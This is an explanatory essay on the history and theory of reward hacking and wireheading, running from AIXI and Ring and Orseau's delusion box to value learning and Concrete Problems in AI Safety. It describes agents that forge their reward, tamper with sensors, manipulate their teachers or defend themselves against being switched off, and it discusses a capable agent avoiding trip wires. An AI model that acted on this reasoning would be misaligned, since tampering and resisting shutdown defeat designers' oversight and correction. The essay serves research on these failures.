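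Simpler repairs can work, but whether they do depends on the numbers. A prize of more than 200 points would make finishing worthwhile even with the original target reward. So would rewarding each target only once, since a circling boat would then earn just 54.2 points. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus can still change which path an agent prefers. For example, it might send the boat on a long detour to a target far off the course.

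An experiment by Ng and his co-authors suggests a better way to reward targets. Their agent had to collect numbered flags on a grid in order and then go to a goal. They made the number of flags collected part of the state and based the potential on that number. Someone designing the boat's reward could do the same with targets, so that the first hit on each one would raise the potential and later hits would earn nothing.

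### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem is about optimal policies, and an agent that is still learning doesn't have one yet. The navigation task in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* includes lava, which ends the episode. One of the paper's potentials is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that the start is at −1. Halfway to the goal, a step forward earns a bonus of at most 0.12, but a step into the lava earns 0.5, because the potential jumps from −0.5 to the zero that the proof requires at the end of an episode. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent ends in the lava or at the goal, so an optimal agent still heads for the goal. But an agent that is still learning may find the 0.5 bonus long before it finds the goal.

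The theorem also can't correct a base reward that is itself wrong, which matters for the boat that circled for targets in the video game CoastRunners. Krakovna and colleagues call its target reward a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, and they note that potential-based rewards don't do this. But OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), written by the researchers who trained the agent, reports that the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The points for targets were the whole reward, so there was no separate reward for finishing that a better bonus could have preserved. Bahrpeyma argues more generally that when one reward replaces another, invariance with respect to the original task is undefined unless something explicitly connects the two.

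Suppose the invented boat's base reward is 20 points per target, with no 100-point prize. Circling then earns 200 and finishing earns 54.2. If the designer adds the potentials from the table, the theorem guarantees that circling remains optimal. The description by Krakovna and colleagues makes sense if the "true" reward is the one the designers had in mind, but the theorem applies only to a reward that somebody has written down. Adding potentials would likewise have preserved the toppling towers that Sims got by scoring creatures on speed.

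The theorem also does not protect a reward from an agent that can change it. The cleaning robot that rewrites its reward software could rewrite the bonus as well. A theorist could model this by including the software's contents in the state, so that rewriting the software becomes one more action. The sum would still telescope, but the theorem would then preserve rewriting as the optimal policy.

Taping over the lens has a similar result. If the software computes the potential from the photographs, a picture of a clean floor raises it only once, so the robot can't collect that bonus repeatedly. But the robot still gets a point of base reward for every false photograph.

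The theorem did connect accidents with theory within reinforcement learning. It came a year after the bicycle paper, and Ng and colleagues say it explains some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping. Ring and Orseau introduced the delusion box twelve years after the theorem, but it would have been little help to them because they were asking what happens when an agent can interfere with its own observations. Whether a wireheading paper cites the theorem is therefore weak evidence of whether its authors knew about looping agents.

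## Why would an ideal agent deceive its own sensors?

An ideal agent that maximises reward would deceive its own sensors if the reward reached it through those sensors, because forging the signal can yield more reward than doing the task. Theorists usually make this argument about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable model of a reward-maximising agent that considers every computable environment. Unlike the simulated cyclist, which rode in circles because its designers had chosen a bad bonus, AIXI would have a reason to tamper with its reward signal even if its designers had chosen the reward perfectly.

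### How AIXI chooses

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent that exchanges signals with its environment in cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an input consisting of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The agent aims to maximise the total reward $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m$ over a lifetime of $m$ cycles.

AIXI doesn't know exactly how its environment works, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs. A program that is $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler explanations count for more, and AIXI discards any program that contradicts what it has observed. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted average of future reward across the remaining programs.

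Suppose that only two programs survive, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1. In the short program's world, only the robot's supervisor can set its reward. In the long program's world, the robot can also set it by opening a panel. Honest work would earn 25 points over the rest of the robot's life in either world. Trying the panel would earn 50 points if it works, and if it doesn't, the wasted time would reduce the total to 23. The average for trying the panel is

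$$\frac{8 \times 23 + 1 \times 50}{9} = 26$$

so the robot tries it, although it thinks the panel will probably do nothing.

No computer could run AIXI, because it considers infinitely many programs and there is no general way to find out what each will do. Hutter also defines a version that considers only programs up to length $l$ and runs each for at most time $t$. Its computation time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$, so a length limit of 100 bits multiplies $t$ by more than $10^{30}$.

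AIXI is so prone to tampering because its reward comes from the environment, along with everything else it observes. Its reasoning is safe from the environment, because Hutter's model treats the two as separate machines, each with private memory that the other cannot reach. Hutter had the environment supply the reward because he expected that people would eventually be the environment and tell the agent what was good and bad. But if a robot controlled by AIXI can reach the wire that carries its reward, some program on AIXI's list describes that wire, and AIXI will evaluate pulling on it like any other action.

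### Early arguments about the reward channel

Hutter raised the problem himself in his 2005 book on AIXI. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening its human teachers, and that AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. He thought AIXI would probably resist doing so because the hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run, and he pointed out that most people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason.

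Eliezer Yudkowsky was less hopeful, arguing that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on that channel to train it. In a 2003 mailing-list debate, he explained why a failure of this general kind might go unnoticed. If a programmer punishes a purely selfish AI whenever it fails to cooperate, the training seems to work while the AI is weak and depends on the programmer, because cooperation serves its interests. The AI stops cooperating only when it is capable enough to do better alone, and by then it may be too late to correct it.

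Yudkowsky liked AIXI as a test case because its definition was complete. People who were still building a system could answer any objection by promising a future feature, but nobody could do that for AIXI. Bill Hibbard, one of the people he had argued with, was still defending reinforcement learning in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a response to a draft by Yudkowsky. Hibbard called reinforcement learning simply a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and said that Yudkowsky had confused it with one particular algorithm. Six years later, Hibbard published a remedy for wireheading.

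Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Schmidhuber and a colleague take a more reassuring view of machines that can alter themselves. They explain that the proof requirement also protects the machine's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, because the machine can change that rule only if the change is useful according to the current rule.

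In a 2008 paper, Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess machine that values the total number of games it wins and keeps count in its memory. The machine could raise the count without playing, but if its model of the world represents chess and winning correctly, the machine will predict that doing so wins no extra games. Omohundro concluded that such a machine would work hard to avoid becoming a wirehead.

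This reasoning doesn't apply to AIXI, which has a different goal. Omohundro's machine values the games and keeps the count only as a record of them, whereas AIXI values the reward number itself. A forged reward is a success by AIXI's present standard, so AIXI can tamper with its reward without changing its goal.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, built the possibility of forgery into the model. They divided the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the designer cares about, and a delusion box that sits between this world and the agent. When the inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

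$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $d_t$ is a function that turns one observation into another. The agent writes this function. Each of its actions is a pair $\langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, consisting of a program for the box and an ordinary action in the inner environment. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

A cleaning robot with such a box might receive a photograph of a dirty floor and a reward of 0. It could program the box to change the reward to 1 and leave the photograph alone, or to replace both. For simplicity, Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read the program.

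They then ask what four ideal agents would do with the box. The agents all plan in the same way as AIXI, and differ only in what they value and how far ahead they look:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | A high reward in each observation | Sets its reward to 1 |
| Goal seeker | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, as early as possible | Feeds itself those observations |
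| Prediction seeker | Predicting its next observation correctly | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids using it constantly |

The goal seeker's utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. Suppose the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal takes 3 steps, while reaching the goal without the box takes 10. Under Ring and Orseau's formula, the agent will use the box once it assigns a probability greater than $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128, to the box existing.

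The prediction seeker has to learn how its world works by making mistakes. Roughly speaking, each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining possibilities, by weight. In an environment that starts with a weight of $2^{-20}$, the agent therefore makes about 20 errors. It avoids most of these if it programs the box to show it, say, an endless row of zeros.

An endless row of zeros is useless to the knowledge seeker because its own program produced them and they contain no information about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that this type of agent may be the best basis for a machine with general intelligence. However, their argument covers only an ideal version that already knows which environment it is in, and they claim only that this agent will not use the box consistently. They expect a version that is still learning to behave similarly. A knowledge seeker also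 does not have clean floors as a goal, so it is of limited use to anyone who wants a floor cleaned, even if it does not deceive its sensors.

### The threshold for using the box

A short calculation determines the reward seeker's decision. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Let $P(DB)$ be the probability the agent assigns to a delusion box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if a box exists but the agent doesn't use it.

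If the agent tries to use the box, it gets a reward of 1 when the box exists, and at worst 0 when it doesn't. The average reward is therefore at least $P(DB)$. If the agent doesn't try, it gets $\bar r$ when the box exists, and at best 1 when it doesn't. The average is then at most

$$P(DB)\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB)$$

The agent is certain to prefer the box when the lowest possible value of using it exceeds the highest possible value of not using it:

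$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB)$$

Moving the terms with $P(DB)$ to the left gives $P(DB)(2 - \bar r) > 1$, and so

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that earns nothing honestly ($\bar r = 0$) will use the box once it is more than 50% sure that the box exists. The threshold rises to about 67% for $\bar r = 0.5$ and about 91% for $\bar r = 0.9$, because an agent that already does well has less to gain from cheating.

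These figures are upper limits because the derivation assumes the worst result from trying the box and the best from leaving it alone. If honest work earns $\bar r$ in either world, and trying a box that isn't there earns nothing, the agent will try the box whenever $P(DB) > \bar r$. The threshold is lower still when an attempt sacrifices little reward. The robot with the panel made its attempt at a probability of 1 in 9.

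The argument is weaker in explaining how the agent becomes so sure. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to raise $P(DB)$ as high as necessary. Yet elsewhere in the paper they describe an ideal agent that stops exploring forever after a bad experience, and they use a proof technique that Orseau had earlier applied to AIXI. The calculation therefore shows what a reward seeker does once it believes it can forge its reward, but not that it will ever find out that it can.

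Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine design would not stop a reward-seeking agent from using the delusion box. The design's safeguard keeps a machine from abandoning its present utility function, but the agent uses the box because doing so increases its utility under that function.

### When the agent has something to lose

So far the agent could use the box without risk, because nothing in the environment could harm it. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the inner environment, where other things can read and rewrite it. An outside computer runs whatever code is there. They also introduce a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

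Ring and Orseau then show, for a simple case, that a reward seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. The only harm the environment can do in this case is to replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. While the reward seeker's code is intact, it programs the box to give it a reward of 1, and if the environment replaces it, the reward falls to 0. Its reward therefore always equals the survival agent's utility, and two ideal agents with the same utility and the same planning horizon make the same choices.

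The result also requires the agent to keep receiving information about the world alongside its forged reward, so that it can see danger coming. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box with human drug use, but point out that the agent, unlike a human user, keeps its ability to reason and its contact with the world. They find the goal seeker and the prediction seeker more like people in this respect, since both have to replace their observations and so lose that contact. Before using the box, a goal seeker might try to reach safety "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment".

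This undermines Hutter's hope that AIXI would resist tampering for the sake of its survival. A reward seeker that cares about its future can both forge its reward and stay alive, and the forged reward gives it a strong reason to defend itself against anyone who might switch it off.

However, the proof depends on what the simpleton does. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, high rewards would continue after the original agent had gone, so maximizing reward would no longer require the agent to survive. Ring and Orseau believe that the result holds more generally "under reasonable circumstances", but they prove only the special case. They say that most of the paper consists of "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, also notes that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs.

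The reward seeker's threshold follows from simple algebra, given the assumptions. A goal seeker's behavior in a dangerous world is much less certain, and Ring and Orseau offer two likely outcomes without deciding between them.

### Learning what to value

Daniel Dewey presented a possible remedy at the same 2011 conference, in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise reward, which is not what people want. His alternative, a value learner, starts with many possible utility functions and gives each a probability, which it updates as it gains experience. It chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

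$$\sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h')\, U(h')$$

where $h$ is its history so far, $h'$ is a possible complete history, and $U$ is a possible utility function.

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that brings someone a sandwich and can fly either to their home or to their workplace. Suppose the drone is 70% sure that they want the sandwich at work. If it flies straight there, it has a 70% chance of being useful. If it phones first, it will know the right place by the time it delivers. The formula scores each future by what the agent will believe in that future, so the drone has a reason to ask. This way of scoring makes value learning attractive, but it is also a weakness, because the agent may be able to influence those beliefs dishonestly.

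*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives an example of such manipulation by a chess-playing agent. The agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns a 2/3 probability to its designer valuing a loss at −1 and a 1/3 probability to the designer valuing it at +1. The designer would want it to take the neutral position. But the agent can lose on purpose and jam its reward sensor at 1, which manufactures evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy. It will then be certain that losing is worth +1, because the other utility function would have given a reward of −1. The value of this plan is therefore 1, so the agent prefers it to the neutral position.

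In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Dewey answers a similar worry by saying that a properly designed utility function takes the reliability of the agent's sensors into account. If the agent tampers with a sensor, evidence of this will appear in its history, and the utility function will discount whatever the sensor reports afterwards. The forum post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* is more sceptical about basing utility on the whole history, objecting that the function still receives only what the agent can see, rather than what is going on outside.

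Dewey is right that an agent's history can reveal tampering if it includes the agent's actions. The cleaning robot's history would show that it had put tape over its lens. But the designer would have to identify in advance every series of movements that amounts to tampering, and Everitt and Hutter think this is typically very hard to get right.

In a newsgroup exchange between Tyler and Welch (2011), Welch agreed with Dewey that reward maximisers would wirehead, but objected that value learners would too, because hardware also computes their values. One reply, suggested by Omohundro's chess machine, is that an agent judges a change to its hardware by its current values. This answers the objection for an agent that considers rewriting its values, but not for one that forges the evidence from which it learns them.

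Yampolskiy doubts that any machine's predictions about the effects of changing itself could be accurate enough. If they were right 99% of the time, one self-modification in a hundred would be a mistake, and he expects a superintelligent machine to make trillions of decisions a second. The danger is real, but his calculation treats every decision as a self-modification. A machine that seldom changed its own values would face that danger much less often.

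### Valuing the world instead of the picture

Hibbard introduced his remedy with an example about his dogs. He could neither see nor hear them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and was satisfied that they were reasonably happy. He was judging their welfare by his mental model of the house rather than by what he could sense at the time. If he watched a film that evening, it would fill his senses with false scenes but wouldn't change his beliefs about the dogs.

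He proposed that an artificial agent should work in the same two steps. First it uses its history $h$ to find the most probable model of its environment, $q_0$. Then it calculates utility from the hidden states $z$ of that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

A false observation doesn't change the state of the world, so an agent with a good model gains nothing by creating one.

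Hibbard tested this on paper with a tiny environment of three on/off variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At every step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. $s$ is on if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was on in the previous step, but this result is reversed 1% of the time. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but not $r$, and earns a point whenever it guesses $r$ correctly. It can also replace the two values it sees with any others, which gives it a simple delusion box.

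Hibbard's agent can always guess $r$ correctly if it leaves its observations alone, because $r$ is the previous value of $s$. If it used the box to replace them, it would have to rely on prediction and couldn't see the occasional reversals. Its guesses would be right only about 72% of the time after 70 steps, and eventually they would be no better than a coin toss. The agent therefore doesn't use the box.

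The result depends on the reversals, because without them the agent could predict $r$ perfectly once it had learned the pattern and would have no reason to keep watching. Hibbard acknowledges this, and that he has two examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents.

A bigger practical difficulty is that the designer must specify what the agent should value before the agent has built its model. In the example, the designer specifies "the environment variable that is not observed", which fails if the finished model contains two such variables or none. For a real agent, Hibbard suggests a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the agent must identify both John Smith and his health in its model. He accepts that the method won't work if the designer knows nothing about the environment.

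The model must also be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

Everitt and Hutter accept Hibbard's main point but add two reservations. If the agent's model is a neural network that nobody can interpret, writing a utility function in terms of its states may be very hard. Basing utility on states is also not enough, because a careless designer could define the utility of a state as whatever the reward sensor reports in that state, and the agent would then still jam the sensor. To prevent this, the utility function has to ignore the condition of the sensor.

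### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the main advantage of reinforcement learning, that the designer can reward good results without defining them. In their value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function, $u^*$. In state $s$, the inner reward is $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent never sees this inner reward, only the observed reward $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ represents any corruption of the signal in that state.

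Everitt and Hutter prove that this change alone does not reduce wireheading, because the agent still values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does. They therefore restrict which actions it may take by comparing two of its beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, taking any tampering into account. $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the true utility of state $s$ is $r$. The agent may take an action only if the two probabilities are equal for every reward in every state the action could lead to.

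In the chess example, an agent that loses and jams its sensor is certain to observe a reward of 1, but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that a loss is really worth 1. The probabilities don't match, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing honestly is still allowed, but its expected value is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1) + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

The agent therefore takes the neutral position, as its designer would want.

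The general proof is short. Let $C(u)$ be the agent's present belief in a utility function $u$. After it takes a permitted action and reaches state $s$, the belief it can expect to have on average is

$$C(u) \sum_r \frac{B(r \mid s)}{C(r \mid s)}\, C(r \mid s, u)$$

where $C(r \mid s, u)$ is the probability of reward $r$ if $u$ is the true utility function. The rule makes $B(r \mid s)$ and $C(r \mid s)$ equal, so they cancel. The remaining probabilities cover every possible reward and add up to 1, which leaves just $C(u)$. The agent therefore can't expect any permitted action to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change your belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

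With this result, the value of an action becomes

$$\sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent has nothing to gain by forging it.

The proof covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward. It also assumes that the two beliefs agree wherever the signal is uncorrupted and that at least one action passes the test. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee that agreement in a realistic agent. The rule also lets some corruption through. In the neutral position, both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so a sensor jammed at 0 passes the test.

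To show that the agent would learn the right utility function, Everitt and Hutter also assume that the signal stays uncorrupted unless the agent deliberately corrupts it. They consider this very natural, because tampering usually takes deliberate effort. But the GenProg program that deleted its answer files had no plan. This doesn't refute their assumption, which they made with a planning agent in mind, but it suggests that the assumption would be unsafe for a system that learns by trying things at random.

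They also ran a small computer experiment with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four settings of the reward signal: accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. A standard reward maximiser always chose a state in which the signal was stuck at 3. The restricted agent chose only from the actions that passed the test, and under most settings these all led to accurate signals.

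The experiment confirms that the mathematics works when implemented, but the test problem was easy. Each agent could move directly to any state, and the restricted agent started with two states that the experimenters had guaranteed to be uncorrupted. Everitt and Hutter call their results a tentative starting point.

### Rats, drug users and a circling robot

Ring and Orseau cite six works, all theoretical: Hutter's book and one of his papers, Orseau's work on AIXI, their own companion paper, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, and a 1978 paper on prediction by Ray Solomonoff. Ring listed his address as IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Hutter wrote his 2003 introduction to AIXI. The delusion box therefore grew out of AIXI research intellectually and, to some extent, institutionally.

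Ring and Orseau open the section that introduces the box by warning that designers who want a robot to explore should not simply reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, because it will soon discover that turning in circles is optimal. They give no source, so they may have seen this happen, heard about it from a colleague, or worked it out for themselves. The example is probably not a garbled version of the bicycle story, since this robot has no destination and circles only because circling is an easy way to keep moving without hitting anything.

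The robot's sensors and reward work correctly, so it is an example of specification gaming. Ring and Orseau use it to introduce the general idea of an undesirable shortcut, then turn to what they call a "short-circuit", in which the agent alters its own inputs. The example shows that at least one of them knew that badly chosen rewards make robots misbehave, but none of their statements depends on it.

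Dewey started from I. J. Good's prediction that very intelligent machines would repeatedly improve themselves. Welch complained that Dewey had written an entire paper about reinforcement learning machines without referring to any work in that field. The complaint is a little unfair, since the published paper's abstract does discuss reinforcement learning agents, but it shows how remote the argument seemed to someone who knew that work.

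Hibbard says that introspection, including his thoughts about the dogs, led him to look for this kind of remedy. He cites Olds and Milner's rats to explain the word "wireheading". In 2013 he called the delusion box a precise analogy to the rat experiment, because in both cases an action increases the subject's own reward. He also said that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his wife.

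Yampolskiy wrote in his 2013 survey that examples of wireheading by machines are very rare, and he gave two, both from Eurisko. One is the rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries. In the other, Lenat would leave Eurisko running overnight and find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its own standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and had then met the new standard by doing nothing. This is reward function tampering, because Eurisko altered the standards by which it judged itself.

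Yampolskiy took the example of the self-crediting rule from Omohundro's 2008 paper, so the theoretical literature already included a real accident three years before the delusion box. Hibbard also cites Omohundro's paper, as do Everitt and Hutter, but for its argument that machines will try to preserve their goals.

Yampolskiy's survey defines wireheading broadly enough to include machines that get stuck repeating a rewarded action. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist had done very nearly this 15 years earlier, and Ng, Harada and Russell had explained why, but Yampolskiy cites neither paper. He illustrates the behavior with people and automated scripts that collect points in online games. He probably hadn't heard of the cyclist experiment, since he was actively looking for machine examples and even included counterfeit money and fake product reviews in the survey.

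Some theorists had a reason for not looking at individual cases. According to a passage in the forum post *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, existing methods for checking autonomous agents apply to particular systems and to unwanted results of specific utility functions, while Ring and Orseau's problem applies to broad classes of agents. On this view, a story about one badly rewarded robot would reveal little about reward maximisers in general. The passage then uses the rats of the 1950s to explain the delusion box. The 2014 article *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* defends work on AIXI-like agents as "exploratory engineering", the study of machines that nobody can build yet.

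Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper still relied on an imaginary chess player. It cites the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inferring goals from behaviour, but not the 1999 paper in which Ng, Harada and Russell published their theorem about looping agents.

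## How did the term reward hacking join the two subjects in 2016?

The term joined the two subjects by covering both wireheading, a theoretical problem, and the practical problem of badly chosen scores. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five kinds of accident that a machine learning system might cause, including reward hacking. It happens when a designer's written objective has some clever, easy solution that maximises it but defeats its purpose. They called this "a generalization of the wireheading problem".

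Amodei and his five co-authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted to discuss accidents without invoking superintelligent machines, which they thought encouraged speculation, and to find problems that researchers could study on existing systems. Wireheading was an unlikely choice, because most of the writing on it concerned ideal agents that nobody could build. They acknowledged that work on reward hacking had so far been mostly theoretical.

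### Six causes

Their running example is a robot that cleans an office. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes, and if it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make new ones. They also imagine an agent that finds a buffer overflow in its reward function, a programming error that lets data be written to the wrong part of memory. The agent can use the error to give itself an enormous reward, and nothing in its training marks this as cheating.

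The robot closing its eyes is an example of a partially observed goal. Its task is to clean the office, but its reward can depend only on what its sensors detect. In theory, there is always a reward function based on actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective. For the cleaning robot, this function would have to use every past movement and camera image to estimate how clean each part of the office is. The robot would then gain nothing by shutting its eyes, because the estimate would still include the dirt in its last clear images. But Amodei and colleagues point out that such a function is often far too complicated to use.

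Reward hacking is also more likely in complicated systems, because more code and more possible strategies raise the chance that some strategy exploits a bug. In Super Mario World, certain sequences of moves make the console run any code the player chooses, which an agent could in principle use to set its own score. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites a tool-assisted recording, in which people planned the button presses, so it proves that the exploit exists but not that a learning agent would find it.

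A designer may also want to reward something abstract, such as whether a room looks tidy, and need a neural network to judge it. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make such a network badly wrong. An image can vary in thousands of directions, and if a learned reward function gives absurdly high values in just one of them, an agent can exploit it.

Goodhart's law is the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. A cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, so bleach use could serve as a measure of its work. But if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain instead of cleaning.

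In a feedback loop, the measure reinforces itself. Suppose two equally good advertisements get 52 and 48 clicks in their first week by chance. If the system then shows the leader in a larger font, which doubles its clicks, the second week may bring 100 and 50, which seems to confirm that the leader was better.

Amodei and colleagues call the last cause environmental embedding. Some physical device has to compute the reward, and a sufficiently capable agent could interfere with it. For example, a program that plays a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts the score. They say people often call this failure wireheading. They consider it especially hard to prevent, and especially worrying when a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has a reason to coerce or harm that person.

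The six causes classify failures by what made the objective vulnerable rather than by what the agent interfered with, so they do not match the division between gaming and tampering. A robot that closes its eyes controls the input to its reward function, much as an agent with a delusion box does, but the robot appears under partially observed goals and Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box appears under environmental embedding.

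The umbrella term is therefore convenient but imprecise. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) still classes wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, but argues that the two need different solutions. Designers can deal with most reward hacking by specifying the reward better, whereas preventing wireheading requires agents that cannot gain control of their reward signal.

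### What the paper cited

Amodei and colleagues cite seven works in connection with wireheading. Five are Yampolskiy's survey, Dewey's proposal for value learners, Ring and Orseau's delusion box, Hibbard's model-based utility functions, and Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, published the month before. The other two are a later paper by Dewey on reinforcement learning and a paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on whether a machine will let people switch it off.

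The observed failures are fewer. In the most vivid one, an evolutionary algorithm designed an electronic circuit that was meant to keep time but became a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Two other papers deal with feedback loops, particularly in placing advertisements.

None of these is a reinforcement learning agent that found a loophole in its reward. Amodei and colleagues mention that such agents already use glitches to win video games, but they don't give a specific example. Their 170-entry bibliography leaves out Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist, the theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, Sims's creatures and Lenat's Eurisko.

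These omissions weaken one of their main arguments. They expect some readers to object that each failure is just one designer's mistake, to be fixed by choosing a better objective next time. They reply that reward hacking has appeared in so many fields that it may be a deep and general problem. Sims and other evolutionary researchers could have supplied much more evidence, but most of their anecdotes were not yet in print.

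Among the theorists, Orseau also gave the authors detailed feedback, and Dewey took part in discussions. The paper credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from very advanced AI, with work on wireheading "at a more philosophical level".

### Ten remedies and a delusion box

Amodei and colleagues suggest ten remedies, all of which they describe as preliminary:

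| Remedy | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reward function | A second agent searches for situations that the first one rates highly but a person would not |
| Model lookahead | The agent loses reward for planning to replace its reward function, before it can do so |
| Adversarial blinding | Training prevents the agent from learning how its reward arises |
| Careful engineering | Programmers test or formally verify the code and isolate the reward signal |
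| Reward capping | The designer limits how much reward the agent can get |
| Counterexample resistance | The designer trains a learned reward function on inputs that are meant to fool it |
| Multiple rewards | The designer combines several measures of the same goal |
| Reward pretraining | The reward function learns from examples beforehand and then stays fixed |
| Variable indifference | The agent pursues some variables without trying to influence others, such as its reward function |
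| Trip wires | The designer leaves a tempting weakness in place and stops any agent that exploits it |

Some of these would do little on their own. The robot that rewrites its reward software to award 100 points a photograph collects 5,000 points in an hour. A cap of one point a photograph, enforced from outside the software, would cut this to 50, but cleaning earns only 30, so the robot would still earn more by tampering. It would also still earn 55 by taping a picture over the lens. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about a robot that closes its eyes. They also warn that a capable enough agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing harm in less obvious ways.

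Of the remedies, model lookahead draws most on wireheading theory. Amodei and colleagues explain it using an addictive-drug comparison much like Hibbard's, and cite his 2012 paper and one Everitt co-wrote. Most of the other remedies come from ordinary machine learning, software engineering or computer security.

Amodei and colleagues base their proposed experiment directly on the theory, suggesting more realistic versions of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Researchers could attach such a box to any reinforcement learning environment, but Amodei and colleagues would prefer worlds in which it arises naturally. In a detailed physics simulation, for example, an agent might alter the light waves around itself and so distort what it sees. The aim would be to train agents that pursue the real goal even when they could fool themselves. In their section on oversight, they also suggest a simpler test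 in which an agent playing Atari games can change the displayed score without changing the real one.

Game-playing programs can work without a device like this, so the proposal is good evidence that the theory influenced practical research plans, although in June 2016 it was still only a plan.

### The boat that never finished

On 21 December 2016, six months after the paper, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark published the best-known anecdote about reward hacking in a post for OpenAI. OpenAI had recently begun experimenting with Universe, its software for training and measuring agents. One of its games was CoastRunners, in which players race boats around a course and score points by hitting targets along the way. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of agents' performance on racing games.

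The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Yet it scored 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

Clark and Amodei do not report the scores themselves, the learning algorithm or how many training runs ended in the lagoon. The 20 percent therefore shows how well the exploit scored, but not how likely an agent is to find it. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the story from the post, add that the outcome depended on the course as well as the scoring, since the agent would probably not have circled forever if the game's designers had arranged the targets differently or left out the lagoon. They also call CoastRunners an Atari game, which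 the post does not.

Of the six causes, Goodhart's law fits the boat example best. People who are trying to win a race pick up points as they go, so their scores are a reasonable guide to how well they are racing. The agent was trying only to score, so its score did not show how well it was racing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) rebuilt the problem as a small formal test.

### Did the theory make the boat famous?

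Amodei co-wrote both the paper and the post, so the theory may have helped him see why the boat mattered. The post refers readers to the paper for a longer discussion. It also presents the boat as an example of a general problem, which is that designers often have to reward something easy to measure instead of what they want. Earlier researchers had usually fixed such faults and told colleagues about them informally, but Clark and Amodei wrote an article about one.

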